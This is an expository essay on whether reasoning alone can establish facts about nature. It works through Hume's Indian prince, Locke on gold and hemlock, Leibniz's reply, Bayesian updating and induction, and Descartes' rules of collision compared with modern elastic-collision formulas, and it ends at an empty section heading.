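# Can reasoning alone establish facts about nature? Empiricism, rationalism and the claims made for advanced AI

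## The two positions and the terms of the dispute

Rationalism and empiricism are the two classic positions on where knowledge comes from. Empiricists hold that people learn about the world outside their own minds only through experience, which includes both casual observation, such as a glance out of the window, and laboratory measurement. Rationalists hold that reason alone can discover some truths about that world. An example of the question in dispute is whether someone who had never seen water could work out that it freezes.

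The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* that reasoning alone cannot establish facts about nature. A man would have to be very sagacious, he wrote, to discover by reasoning that cold produces ice without already knowing what cold does. In *Of Miracles*, a later chapter, Hume defended an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. He thought the prince reasoned well, because no one could learn in that warm country how water behaves in a Russian winter. Hume thought a guess by analogy would have misled the prince, because water turns from liquid to solid in a moment rather than stiffening gradually as it gets colder.

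The prince had seen water, and presumably he had also seen wax and molten metal set as they cooled. A modern prince might also know some chemistry. Whether he could "work it out" depends a good deal on which of these he is allowed to use, and on whether a good guess counts.

### Three pairs of terms

"A priori" and "a posteriori" describe justification, meaning whatever gives a person good reason to believe something. Justification is a priori if it is independent of experience and a posteriori if it comes from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* illustrates the difference with two examples. Anyone who understands "2 + 2 = 4" can see that it is true by thinking about it. Experience is needed to learn whether two quarts of any liquid added to two quarts of any other always make four quarts. They do not, because alcohol and water shrink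 slightly when mixed.

Philosophers usually count a claim as "independent of experience" even if people need experience to learn its concepts, as long as experience is not the evidence for it. Most people, for example, had to look at coloured things to learn what red and green are before they could consider whether an object can be red and green all over at once. "A priori" also does not mean "certain". Moser (1998), in *A posteriori*, traces the modern form of the distinction to the *Critique of Pure Reason* by the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. Kant thought it a priori that every event has a cause, but many physicists now believe that some subatomic events are random.

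A truth is necessary if it could not have been false, and contingent if it could have been. It is necessary that three is a prime number. It is contingent that the Earth has one moon, since it might have had two or none. Whether a truth is necessary or contingent does not depend on who knows it or how they know it.

An analytic statement is true by the meanings of its words, and a synthetic statement is true partly because of how things are. "All vixens are female" is analytic because replacing "vixens" with "female foxes" turns it into a truth of logic. "Foxes live in Britain" is synthetic. "All squares are rectangles" is analytic, but philosophers have disputed since Kant whether arithmetic as a whole is analytic.

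Much of the history of the subject consists of arguments over whether the three pairs match up, that is, whether everything known by reason is necessary and true by definition, and everything learned from experience is contingent and synthetic.

### What rationalists claim and empiricists deny

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004) sets out three theses, each of them relative to some subject area.

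- The intuition/deduction thesis: people can know some propositions by intuition, which means seeing directly that they are true, and can know others by deduction, which means deriving them from the first by valid steps. Someone intuits that three is prime and that three is greater than two, and deduces that there is a prime number greater than two.
- The innate knowledge thesis: people have some knowledge as part of their nature. Experience may bring it to mind but does not supply it. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads a young slave to a truth of geometry by asking him questions, and Plato's explanation is that the slave's soul already had the knowledge and was recollecting it.
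- The innate concept thesis: people have some of their concepts as part of their nature. The concept of a perfect triangle is a better candidate than the concept of pain, because everybody has felt pain and nobody has come across a perfect triangle.

Empiricists about a subject hold that experience is the only source of our knowledge and concepts in it. The English philosopher John Locke argued against innate knowledge with a dilemma. If calling a principle innate means that people consciously hold it from birth, the claim is false, since small children do not hold even the principle that the same thing cannot both be and not be. If it means only that people can learn the principle, then everything anyone learns is innate and the claim is trivial. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied that there is something in between, a natural potential to arrive at certain truths.

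Intuition and deduction are harder to assign to one side. The 2013 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counted anyone who accepted any one of the three theses as a rationalist. The 2021 revision treats intuition and deduction as common ground, because most empiricists accept them so long as they deal only with relations among a person's own concepts. An empiricist can agree that reflection shows the concept of God to include omniscience, but denies that such reflection can yield substantive information about the external world, such as whether there is a God.

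Because the theses are relative to a subject, a person can consistently be a rationalist about mathematics and an empiricist about chemistry. This is one reason the labels describe claims better than they describe historical figures. Locke is the standard example of an empiricist, yet he argued in his *Essay* (IV.iii.18) that moral truths can be demonstrated just as theorems can, giving the example that where there is no property there is no injustice. René Descartes, the standard example of a rationalist, relied heavily on sense experience in his natural philosophy, according to one scholarly reading reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

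### Leibniz, Hume and Kant

Leibniz divided truths into necessary truths of reason, whose opposite is impossible, and contingent truths of fact, whose opposite is possible. He argued that the senses supply only instances, and that no number of instances can show that something must always be so. Since mathematicians know that their theorems must be true, he concluded that their proofs cannot rest on the senses, even if nobody would have thought of the theorems without sense experience.

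Hume drew a similar line between relations of ideas and matters of fact. Pythagoras' theorem is a relation of ideas. Thought alone can discover it, and it would hold even if nature contained no triangles. The claim that the sun will rise tomorrow is a matter of fact. Denying it involves no contradiction, so no deductive proof could show the denial to be false.

Kant also distinguished analytic statements, whose predicate is already contained in their subject, from synthetic ones, whose predicate is not. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge, A Priori*, he held that the concept of 12 is not contained in that of 7 + 5, so "7 + 5 = 12" is synthetic, although people know it a priori. He therefore accepted a class of truths that Hume's division does not allow for, the synthetic a priori, and he included geometry in it.

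All three men agreed that reason can know mathematics, but they disagreed over what mathematics is about. Hume held that it concerns only ideas. In the twentieth century, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer put this view bluntly, saying that truths of reason are certain only because they have no factual content. Rationalists object that mathematics seems to be about something more than human concepts, but they must then explain why intuition should be reliable. Eyesight is reliable because objects act on the eye, but the fact that three is prime does not appear to act on anything. The dispute remains open. Laurence Bonjour's *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on* (2005) separates moderate empiricists, who accept a priori justification for matters of definition or meaning, from radical empiricists, who follow the American philosopher W. V. Quine in accepting none.

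Even if rationalists are right about arithmetic, that does little to settle the question about water. Leibniz's argument starts from the necessity of mathematical truths, but it does not seem necessary that ice forms in the cold. A rationalist about nature must also argue that we can tell by reason alone which of several possible worlds is the actual one.

### Kripke's water and the metre bar

The American philosopher Saul Kripke showed in the early 1970s that the necessary and the a priori can come apart in both directions.

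Nobody could have known without chemistry that water is H2O, yet many philosophers, following Kripke, take it to be a necessary truth, one that could not have been otherwise. On their account, speakers use a description to pick out what they mean by "water", as the stuff, whatever it is, that falls as rain, fills the lakes and quenches thirst. They then use the word for that very stuff, so a liquid with some other composition would not be water however much it looked and tasted like it. Other philosophers reply that the only necessary truth here is the general one that what a substance is depends on what it is made of, and that the rest is contingent and learned from experience. If Kripke is right, even a proof that H2O must freeze would not let a person without chemistry conclude that water freezes.

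Conversely, some contingent truths may be knowable a priori. Suppose someone defines "one metre" as the length of a certain bar in Paris at a certain moment. It is contingent that the bar was a metre long at that moment, because if someone had warmed it beforehand, it would have been slightly longer than the length "metre" actually names. But the person who laid down the definition can know that the bar was a metre long then without measuring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this example and "I am here now" as candidates for such truths.

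If that is correct, reason alone can establish a contingent truth, and the slogan that it never can is false as it stands. However, we learn very little about nature from this result. The person's knowledge comes from her own decision about how to use a word. She does not learn whether the bar is longer than her arm or whether it will shrink in the cold, and if someone laid it among three bars of different lengths, she could not tell by thinking which one to pick. Similarly, a person who is lost can know that "I am here now" is true without knowing where she is. The interesting question is whether reason can establish contingent truths that are not by-products of naming things, such as the fact that water freezes.

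### Three things called "reasoning alone"

People who claim that somebody found something out by reasoning alone may mean any of three quite different things.

"Reasoning alone" may mean reasoning from concepts and logic, without any observations. Rationalists and empiricists disagree about whether reasoning in this sense can establish facts about the external world. It seems unlikely to establish how water behaves in winter, because the concept of a clear liquid that people drink includes nothing about freezing.

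They may mean reasoning from observations already made. The prince who has watched wax and molten lead harden as they cool can infer, without observing anything further, that water might do the same. Hume was arguably a little hard on this inference. Lead, like water, turns solid at a definite temperature, so a prince whose craftsmen cast metal had seen something rather like freezing. But the inference relies on experience, so an empiricist can accept it. Empiricism requires some observations but sets no limit on how much a clever reasoner can infer from them.

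Or they may mean calculating from laws already established. Hume wrote that applying mathematics to nature assumes that nature follows certain laws, and that reasoning then helps either to discover those laws or to work out what they imply in a particular instance. His example was the law that the force of a moving body is proportional to its solid contents multiplied by its velocity, or in modern terms mass times velocity. Anyone who knows the law can calculate that one kilogram moving at ten metres per second has the same force as ten kilograms moving at one metre per second, without setting either weight in motion. But Hume insisted that the law itself came from experience, and that no amount of abstract reasoning would have led a step towards it. In the same way, a physicist who had never seen ice, but who knew what water is made of and which laws govern its parts, could in principle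 calculate that it freezes. She would not have observed freezing herself, but she would be relying on a great many observations made by other people.

### Having an idea and having grounds for it

A person in a hot country could guess that water goes hard in the cold. He could also guess that it thickens like honey or crumbles to powder, and conceiving of one of these possibilities gives him no reason to prefer it to the others. Hume made this point about the Indian prince, who might conjecture about what cold does to water but could do no more than that. A conjecture can still be useful, since nobody can test a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. But thinking of a hypothesis does not justify believing it, and stories about brilliant deductions often credit the thinker with a justified belief when he has only thought of a hypothesis.

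Probability theory makes the difference measurable. The prior probability of a hypothesis is the probability that a person gives it before considering the evidence at hand. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new probability once the evidence is in: multiply the prior by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the total probability of the evidence, whether the hypothesis is true or false. Say that the prince gives freezing a prior of 1 in 100. A traveller now reports that he has walked on a frozen river. The prince reckons that the man would say so with probability 0.9 if water does freeze, and with probability 0.1 if it does not, because travellers like to tell tall stories. (The numbers are invented.) Then his new probability is

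0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083,

or about 8 per cent. He is still right to doubt the story, but he should doubt it much less than before. A second traveller of the same reliability, who has not merely copied the first, would bring him to 45 per cent, and a third to 88 per cent. Had he started at one in a million, the same three travellers would have left him below a tenth of one per cent.

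So the conclusion can depend heavily on the prior, and Bayes' rule does not determine where the prior comes from. An empiricist will want to trace the prince's prior of 1 in 100 to his lifelong experience of liquid water and unreliable travellers. A rationalist can hold that reason gives grounds for favouring some hypotheses over others before any observation, for example because they are simpler. On that view, reason contributes to knowledge of nature even where it proves nothing.

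## Locke on gold and hemlock: why experience is needed

In *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Locke asked whether someone who knows that a lump of matter is yellow and heavy and melts in a fire can work out by reasoning whether it will flatten or shatter under a hammer. He answered that the person would have to hit it and see. In a less often quoted part of his argument, he also described what a person would need to know to work out the answer without hitting it.

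### From ideas to knowledge

Locke began with the claim that all our ideas come from experience. He asked his readers to suppose that the mind is at first "white paper, void of all characters". In his account, sensation supplies ideas such as yellow, cold and hard. Reflection, by which he meant a person's awareness of the workings of his own mind, supplies ideas such as doubting and willing. Locke thought that a child who grew up seeing only black and white would have no more idea of scarlet than someone who has never eaten a pineapple has of its taste.

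Even if our ideas come from experience, we might not need a hammer to learn about gold. A geometer who got the idea of a triangle from looking at roofs can still prove things about triangles by thinking. So Locke needed a second claim, about knowledge. He defined knowledge as perceiving that two ideas agree or disagree. We may perceive this directly, by intuition, as when we see that white is not black, or through intermediate ideas, which Locke called demonstration.

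Locke's example of a demonstration is the proof that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles. Nobody can see this by direct comparison, because we cannot lay the three angles side by side in our minds and measure them. But we can draw a line through the top corner, parallel to the base. The angles this line forms on either side of the top angle equal the two base angles. Together, these three angles form a straight line, which equals two right angles. Anyone who follows each step knows the result for every triangle, including those they have never seen.

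Locke sorted everything we can know into four kinds. "Blue is not yellow" is a truth of identity, the theorem about the triangle is a truth of relation, and "God is" is a truth of real existence. "Iron is susceptible of magnetical impressions" is a truth of co-existence, meaning that one quality occurs together with others in the same thing. Nearly everything a chemist wants to know is of this last kind, where Locke thought we can perceive almost no agreement between our ideas.

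### The list and the thing

Locke held that our idea of gold is a list of qualities that people have found together. Gold is yellow, heavy, fusible and malleable. It is "fixed", which meant that it does not waste away in fire, and it dissolves in aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid. Locke called this list the nominal essence of gold, because we call a thing "gold" if it has those qualities. He called the inner constitution that produces them the real essence. He supposed that this was the shape, arrangement and motion of particles too small to see, but he thought nobody knew what these were in gold.

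Locke wrote that the two essences are the same in a triangle but different in the gold ring on his finger. "Triangle" means a space enclosed by three lines, and all the other properties of a triangle follow from that. He called the ring gold because of its colour and weight, but those properties depended on something he had no idea of.

Someone reasoning about gold therefore has only the list of its qualities to work from, and Locke could find no visible link between one quality and the next. A person who has found four of them together cannot be certain of the fifth, "how highly probable soever it may be". On whether a certain yellow, heavy, fusible body is malleable, Locke wrote, "Experience here must teach me what reason cannot", and even a successful trial makes him certain only of the piece he has tried. He was right to be careful, because gold containing a very small amount of lead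 is still yellow, heavy and fusible but can crack under the hammer.

According to Locke, whether we can be certain that all gold is malleable depends on what we mean by "gold". If our definition includes malleability, then anything that is not malleable is not gold, and the statement is certain. But it is certain only in the way that "a centaur is four-footed" is certain, because it is about how we use a word. If our definition leaves malleability out, the statement is about the metal, and we can no longer be certain of it. Adding more qualities to the definition does not help, because the same question comes up about any quality still left out. Locke's distinction is close to the later one between analytic and synthetic statements, and it is a good test for any claim to have derived a fact about nature from a definition.

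Locke allowed a few exceptions. He thought we can see by reflection that whatever has a shape is extended, that two bodies cannot be in the same place, and that no part of a thing can have two colours at once. He explained an opal's apparent two colours by saying that viewers in different positions receive light from different parts of the stone. So he held that reason can reach some general truths about bodies, though not the ones that would help a chemist.

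Locke, though a friend of Isaac Newton, concluded that natural philosophy "is not capable of being made a science". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that rationalists and empiricists alike took *scientia* to mean certain knowledge of the necessary connections that explain why things are as they are. A good experimental result does not meet that standard, but Locke still valued such results. He expected a practised experimenter to guess better than someone unfamiliar with the subject, and he thought that whoever made quinine bark known had saved more lives than the founders of hospitals.

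### What better eyes would reveal

Locke then conceded that if we could discover the figure, size, texture and motion of the particles of two bodies, we would know "without trial" several of their effects on one another, just as we know the properties of a square. Someone who knew the particles of rhubarb, hemlock, opium and a human body as a watchmaker knows a watch could predict that "rhubarb will purge, hemlock kill, and opium make a man sleep". A watchmaker can likewise predict that a scrap of paper on the balance will stop the watch. Nitric acid dissolves silver but not gold, and aqua regia dissolves gold but not silver. Locke thought this might be no more puzzling to a person who could see the particles than the fact that one key opens a lock and another does not.

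In a later chapter he went further. If we had ideas of real essences, he wrote, we could work out how gold behaves even if no gold existed, just as a geometer can study triangles without having one to look at. Locke is the standard example of an empiricist, yet this passage suggests that chemists need experiments only because they cannot see well enough.

Locke imagined a man with "microscopical eyes". Microscopes had already shown that blood, which looks red all over to the naked eye, consists of a few red globules in a clear liquid. But Locke doubted that such a man would be better off. The man might see exactly how the spring of a clock works but be unable to take in the dial and read the time. Locke also offered what he called a wild fancy, that spirits may be able to reshape their eyes to suit whatever they are looking at.

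The watchmaker can predict what paper will do in this particular watch without trying it, but only because he has handled paper and brass. That experience taught him that paper can jam a wheel, that one brass tooth pushes another instead of passing through it, and that a file takes off metal. Someone who knew nothing about how solid bodies behave could not say what the watch would do, even with a complete drawing of it. Similarly, nobody could predict the effect of hemlock from a map of every particle in the plant and in the man who eats it without also knowing the laws by which particles act on one another. Locke seems to have seen this, since he said elsewhere that we should first have to know what changes one body regularly produces in another, and how.

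Locke also thought that some obstacles would remain even with better eyes. He could conceive how one body's motion changes another's, but not how any motion of particles produces the sensation of yellow or the taste of sugar. A chemist with microscopical eyes might therefore predict that gold will flatten and still be unable to predict how it looks.

He also pointed out that the qualities of a thing depend on its surroundings. He wrote that a piece of gold far away from all other bodies would lose its colour and weight, and that water by itself would stop being fluid. This was a good guess, since gold has no colour in the dark, its weight depends on the pull of another body such as the Earth, and water in a vacuum boils and freezes. So someone who knew everything about the inside of a piece of gold, but nothing about the rest of the world, would not know how it behaves.

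### How far Locke meant it

Scholars disagree about whether Locke believed that the effects of hemlock follow from its particles as the angles of a triangle follow from its definition. Two passages in the same chapter suggest he did not. In one, he says we cannot discover by thinking whether God has given "some systems of matter, fitly disposed, a power to perceive and think". In the other, he says we can find no natural connection that explains why matter holds together, why particles cause sensations, or even why bodies pass on motion by the rules they do, and can only attribute these things to "the arbitrary will and good pleasure of the Wise Architect".

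If God attached powers to matter by decree, then those powers do not follow from the size and shape of its particles, and even someone who could see the particles of hemlock could not tell from them that it kills. The historian of philosophy Margaret Wilson argued in 1979 that Locke did think God attached powers this way, and that this conflicts with his comparison between real essences and triangles. Michael Ayers replied in 1981 that Locke's God adds a power to matter by arranging the matter suitably, and that the connection between the matter and the power looks arbitrary only to people who cannot see the arrangement.

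The words "fitly disposed" favour Ayers, and so does Locke's saying only that we cannot discover the connections, which leaves open whether they exist. Locke's published letter to Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, supports the other side, because it is hard to read as a complaint that our eyesight is too weak. Locke wrote that he had thought bodies could act only by pushing, until Newton's book persuaded him that they attract one another. He could not see how to derive attraction from the idea of matter, so he concluded that God can give bodies powers beyond anything we can derive from that idea.

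Locke may not have settled the matter. He hedges his concession, saying that we would know "several" effects of one body on another, and that gold and silver would "perhaps" be no harder to understand than keys and locks. The two readings differ on how much Locke thought reasoning alone could establish. On Ayers's reading, a mind with enough information about particles could work out what hemlock does, while on Wilson's, somebody has to observe at least some of the powers of matter, however much he knows about its structure.

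### The King of Siam

Locke thought that people mostly have no certainty about nature and must go by probability. They judge a claim by how well it fits their own experience and by how far they can trust the people who make it. When these conflict, a person can be wrong without being stupid. Locke tells of a Dutch ambassador who told the King of Siam that water in Holland sometimes became so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's strange stories so far, because he took him for a sober and honest man, "but now I am sure you lie". Hume's story of the Indian prince is a version of this one.

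The king had seen a great deal of water and none of it had ever frozen, but he had seen all of it in a warm country. He would have learned almost nothing about water at minus 5 degrees by watching it for another ten thousand mornings at 25. A regularity can hold without exception over the whole range that someone has observed and then fail just outside it, and the observations may not show where it will fail. By Locke's own standard, the king was entitled to think the story very improbable but not to be sure that it was false.

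The ambassador was extrapolating too, since presumably nobody had ever led an elephant on to a Dutch canal. He had seen ice carry people, and perhaps loaded sledges, and inferred that thick enough ice would carry something heavier. He was right and the king was wrong, though both men reasoned beyond what they had seen. Someone who knows that ice gets steadily stronger as it thickens, while water changes abruptly at a single temperature, can explain why only the ambassador's inference worked, but people learned both of these facts from experience.

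### Hume's Adam

Hume agreed with Locke that experience is needed, but dropped Locke's condition about better eyes. In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines Adam just after his creation, with perfect powers of reasoning and no experience. Adam could see that water is clear and that it flows, but he could not have worked out from this that he would drown in it. Nor could he have worked out, by seeing a fire glow and feeling its heat, that it would kill him if he stepped into it.

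An effect is a different event from its cause, so Adam will not find the effect in the cause, however carefully he examines it. He can imagine any number of things happening when he puts his head under water without contradicting himself, and reason gives him no ground for expecting one rather than another. Only experience of what has happened to creatures under water can give him that ground.

Hume expected his readers to agree that they could not have discovered by pure thought that gunpowder explodes or that a magnet attracts iron. He thought the same was true of familiar events, such as one billiard ball setting another moving. The first ball might bounce straight back, or both balls might come to rest, and neither outcome involves a contradiction. Hume thought that familiarity misleads many people into believing they would have known the result at once, without ever having seen a collision.

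This example counts against Locke where he was most hopeful. He thought that when one body pushes another, we have at least some insight into what must happen. If Hume is right, we have none. The watchmaker's confidence in his cogs then comes entirely from experience, and someone with microscopical eyes who looked at a dose of hemlock would see many small collisions but would have to learn their outcomes by watching.

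The limit Locke describes comes from what the knower lacks, so sharper senses or knowledge of real essences would remove at least part of it. Hume's limit applies to any mind, because a cause and its effect are two distinct things. An angel who had studied how particles behave might correctly predict that hemlock will kill a man who had never eaten it, but the angel would be relying on those observations.

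Hume's conclusion about knowledge holds even if he was wrong to assume that whatever we can conceive is possible. If Kripke is right that water could not have been anything but H2O, then people who once conceived of it as an element were conceiving of something impossible. Some philosophers hold that water's causal powers are essential to it too, so that a liquid people could breathe would not be water, however much it looked like it. They may be right, but Adam would still have to find out whether the liquid in front of him is water or the breathable one, and he cannot tell by looking.

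According to Millican (*2007 Enquiry Introduction*), the practical consequence is that science must proceed by experiment and by organizing observations, not by a priori speculation. He adds that the twentieth century vindicated this outlook, and mentions the successes of relativity theory.

### The problem of induction

Hume's other argument concerns people who do have experience. Suppose Adam has now seen several animals drown and expects the next one to drown too. What reason does he have for expecting this?

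Hume observed that every inference of this sort assumes that the cases we have not observed resemble the ones we have. Deduction cannot justify this assumption, since there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change. Experience cannot justify it either, because to infer from its past success that it will keep working, we must already assume it. Hume recognised no other kind of reasoning about matters of fact, so he concluded that reason does not justify induction and that people expect the future to be like the past out of habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought that we presuppose causation out of habit rather than know it.

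Probability theory makes it easier to see where the assumption comes in, though it does not remove the difficulty. Hume liked to use the example of bread. Suppose a man has eaten ten loaves and all of them nourished him. One way to be impartial beforehand is to treat every possible sequence of nourishing and useless loaves as equally probable. For eleven loaves there are 2 to the power of 11, or 2,048, such sequences. Ten good loaves rule out all but two of them, one in which the eleventh loaf nourishes him and one in which it does not. The probability that the eleventh loaf is good is therefore still one half, as it was before he ate any. On this assumption, he learns nothing about the next loaf from those he has eaten, even if he has eaten ten thousand.

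He could instead treat every possible proportion of good loaves, from none to all, as equally probable. In that case a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out gives

(10 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 11/12,

or about 92 per cent, for the next loaf. Both starting points look impartial. But the man who starts from proportions gives eleven good loaves in a row a probability of 1 in 12 before he has tasted any, whereas the man who starts from sequences gives it 1 in 2,048. The first man can learn from bread because he already leaned towards worlds in which loaves are alike.

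This is awkward for empiricists, because a person needs a suitable prior before he can learn from experience, so he cannot have got all of that prior from experience. But a rationalist who says that reason supplies it has to explain how reason knows that the world is one where learning from experience works.

The problem of induction gives no advantage to someone who would rather calculate than experiment, because he calculates from laws and he too assumes that they will hold tomorrow. Hume thought that nobody could stop making such inferences, and he did not advise anyone to try.

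### Leibniz's reply

Leibniz answered Locke almost section by section in the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue in which one speaker presents Locke's views and the other presents Leibniz's. Locke died in 1704, while Leibniz was still working on the book, and Leibniz did not want to publish a refutation of a dead man. It came out only in 1765, almost fifty years after Leibniz's death. Leibniz died before Hume's *Enquiry* appeared in 1748, so any arguments in the *New Essays* that count against Hume were not written as replies to him.

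Leibniz compared the mind to a block of veined marble rather than to Locke's white paper. If the veins already mark out the figure of Hercules, Hercules is in a sense innate in the block, although a sculptor must still work to bring him out. Leibniz thought that the mind similarly has its own inclinations towards certain truths, which experience brings out. He amended the old maxim that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, adding "except the intellect itself".

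To support his claim that no number of instances can prove a necessary truth, Leibniz gave an example much like the King of Siam's. All the peoples known to the ancient Greeks and Romans had seen day and night alternate every twenty-four hours. They would have been wrong to conclude that this happens everywhere, Leibniz wrote, because visitors to the Arctic island of Nova Zembla found that it does not. He thought animals are easy to trap because they rely on instances alone. A person who knows the reason for a regularity can predict where it will fail. Someone who knows that the Earth spins on a tilted axis can work out, without going to the Arctic, that the sun will stay down for weeks there in winter.

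This is a fair point against anyone who thinks of science as a collection of observed cases, and a theory of that kind about water would have helped the king. But astronomers needed observations to find out that the Earth is tilted. Reasoning then let them draw a conclusion about places where they had not been.

Leibniz's most direct answer to Locke rests on the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything has a reason why it is so and not otherwise. Leibniz thought that God would violate this principle if he attached powers to matter arbitrarily. Except in miracles, God gives things only those qualities that can arise intelligibly from their natures. Leibniz thought that even a pain must have some natural relation to the bodily motions that cause it, perhaps like the relation between a circle and the ellipse it projects on to a tilted surface. If he was right, hemlock's effects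 follow from its nature, and a mind that fully understood that nature would see why hemlock kills.

No human mind could fully understand it, however. In papers from the 1680s, Leibniz held that in every true statement the concept of the subject contains the predicate. A person can show this in a finite number of steps if the truth is necessary, but the analysis never ends if it is contingent. He compared these cases to the old procedure for finding a common measure of two lengths. With lengths of 21 and 15 centimetres, the 15 goes into the 21 once and leaves 6, the 6 goes into the 15 twice and leaves 3, and the 3 goes into the 6 exactly. The procedure stops there, and 3 centimetres measures both lengths. With the diagonal and side of a square, the side goes into the diagonal once and leaves a remainder, the remainder goes into the side twice and leaves a smaller one, and this goes on for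 ever. Only God, who takes in the whole infinite series at once, knows contingent truths without experience. Leibniz agreed with Locke that people must test a particular lump to find out whether it is malleable.

The comparison with marble is more convincing as an account of how the mind works than as a reason to trust it. A block's veins might mark out Hercules when the correct figure is Apollo. Likewise, an innate inclination to believe something is evidence for it only if we have some reason to think our inclinations match the world. Leibniz appealed to God to supply that reason, and a modern defender of innate knowledge can appeal to evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that natural selection has given us innate knowledge of some everyday psychology, such as that injuries tend to cause pain. This is plausible for beliefs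 that helped our ancestors survive, but natural selection gives us much less reason to trust our inclinations about the particles in gold.

Even if the principle of sufficient reason is true, it implies only that there is some reason why the lump will flatten or shatter, not which it will do. Predicting that requires a further premise about what counts as a good reason. Leibniz's was that God chooses the best, which he also used in his work on motion. It is also doubtful that the principle is true. An event without a reason involves no obvious contradiction, and if some subatomic events are random, they count against Leibniz's principle as much as against Kant's claim that every event has a cause.

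Leibniz's infinite analysis faces what commentators call the problem of lucky proof. If the concept of a certain lump of gold contains its malleability, someone analysing that concept might reach malleability at the third step. He would then have a finite proof of a contingent truth, which Leibniz said was impossible. The comparison with the square does not help Leibniz much either. After the first step, each remainder fits twice into the length before it, with some left over. Mathematicians can prove that this pattern never changes, so they know the whole infinite series without going through it. If an endless analysis can have a pattern that a finite mind can grasp, Leibniz needed a further argument to show that the analysis of gold has no such pattern.

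## Descartes' rules of collision: laws of motion derived from reason

In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes claimed to derive seven rules for the speeds and directions of two bodies after they collide, using only reasoning that began with the nature of God. About a hundred years later, Hume thought that nobody could tell by reasoning alone what a billiard ball will do when another strikes it. The question is whether someone who had never watched a collision could work out its result as Descartes did.

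Most of Descartes' rules were wrong. Leibniz and the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens both showed this with hardly any new experiments, so reasoning played a large part in both making and exposing the mistakes.

### From God to the seven rules

Descartes held that matter is simply extension in length, breadth and depth. He thought that God put motion into it at the creation and has kept the world in existence ever since. He took God's perfection to mean that God never changes, in himself or in how he acts, apart from miracles. Descartes concluded that God always preserves as much motion in the world as he put there at the start.

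Descartes measured a body's motion by multiplying its size by its speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Physics* gives the example of a body of size 3 and speed 5 that collides with one of size 2 and speed 4. Together they have 15 + 8 = 23 units of motion, and they must still have 23 after the collision. Direction does not count, so a ball that bounces straight back at its old speed has as much motion as before.

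He then derived three laws from God's unchanging way of acting:

- Everything stays in the same state unless something else changes it, so a moving body keeps moving.
- A moving body tends to go in a straight line, because God preserves its motion as it is now and not as it was a moment ago. A stone whirling in a sling has been going round in a circle, but that is a fact about its past, and it flies off straight when the thrower lets go.
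- A body that hits a stronger one changes direction and loses no motion. A body that hits a weaker one pushes it along and loses as much motion as it gives.

To apply his law about collisions, Descartes had to decide which body is stronger. He judged a body's strength mainly by its size and speed, and assumed that the stronger body alone always determines the outcome. The resulting seven rules cover two perfectly hard bodies that meet on a single line with nothing else around. The table compares six of them with the modern formulas for elastic balls, which lose no energy when they collide. Mass replaces Descartes' "size", and a minus sign means motion to the left.

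| Rule | Masses | Speeds before | Speeds after, according to Descartes | Speeds after, elastic balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| 2 | 1.01 and 1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | −0.990 and 1.010 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1.01 and −1 | 1.005 and 1.005 | −1 and 1.01 |
| 4 | 1 and 1.01 | 1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | −0.005 and 0.995 |
| 5 | 1.01 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.502 and 0.502 | 0.005 and 1.005 |
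| 6 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | the first passes on part of its speed and bounces back with the rest | 0 and 1 |

Rule 7 covers a small ball that catches up with a larger, slower one. Depending on their sizes and speeds, the small ball pushes the larger one along, bounces back with all its motion, or bounces back with part of it. Descartes added that these matters need no proof because they are self-evident. In the French edition of 1647, he wrote that even if experience seemed to show the opposite, we would have to trust our reason more than our senses.

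Only rule 1 is right for elastic balls. Rule 5 happens to be right for balls of soft clay, which stick together, but Descartes meant it for hard ones.

His first two laws were much more successful. Newton later combined them in his own first law of motion, and they were an advance on the common belief that moving bodies come to rest of their own accord. But unlike modern physicists, Descartes still thought of rest and uniform motion as different states. He was also right that collisions conserve something, though it is not size times speed.

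Even Descartes' successful laws probably do not follow from God's constancy. We cannot apply the principle that everything stays in the same state until we decide what counts as a state. If a body's state is its position, a javelin should stop as soon as it leaves the thrower's hand. If its state is its motion around a centre, a stone should keep circling when it leaves the sling. Descartes took the state to be speed and direction. The javelin and the sling, both of which he mentions, are good reasons for that choice, but they are observations. Similarly, an unchanging God might preserve the total of size times speed, size times the square of speed, or some quantity nobody has thought of.

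### A ball one per cent heavier

Rule 4 is the oddest of the seven. Suppose a ball strikes a resting ball that is one per cent heavier, which for billiard balls is a difference of less than two grams. According to Descartes, the first ball bounces back at full speed and the second does not move. He thought this would happen however fast the first ball was going, so even a ball fired from a cannon could not move one that was slightly heavier.

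The elastic formulas give

(1 − 1.01) / (1 + 1.01) ≈ −0.005

for the speed of the first ball afterwards, and

2 / (1 + 1.01) ≈ 0.995

for the second. The first ball almost stops, and the second leaves with nearly all its speed, which is roughly what billiard players see.

Descartes had two reasons for his answer. He thought that a body at rest resists a fast body more than a slow one, in proportion to the speed, so extra speed would not help the lighter ball move the heavier one. In a letter of 1645 to his friend Claude Clerselier, he also argued that colliding bodies change as little as they can. To push the heavier ball along, the lighter one would have to give up slightly more than half of its own motion. Descartes thought that turning round would be a smaller change.

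Whether that is a smaller change depends on how we measure change. If direction counts, going from 1 to −1 is a change of 2, much more than going from 1 to nearly 0. Descartes also compared bouncing back only with the two balls moving off together. He did not consider that the first ball might stop and the second move off, which is close to what happens.

### What Descartes left to experiment

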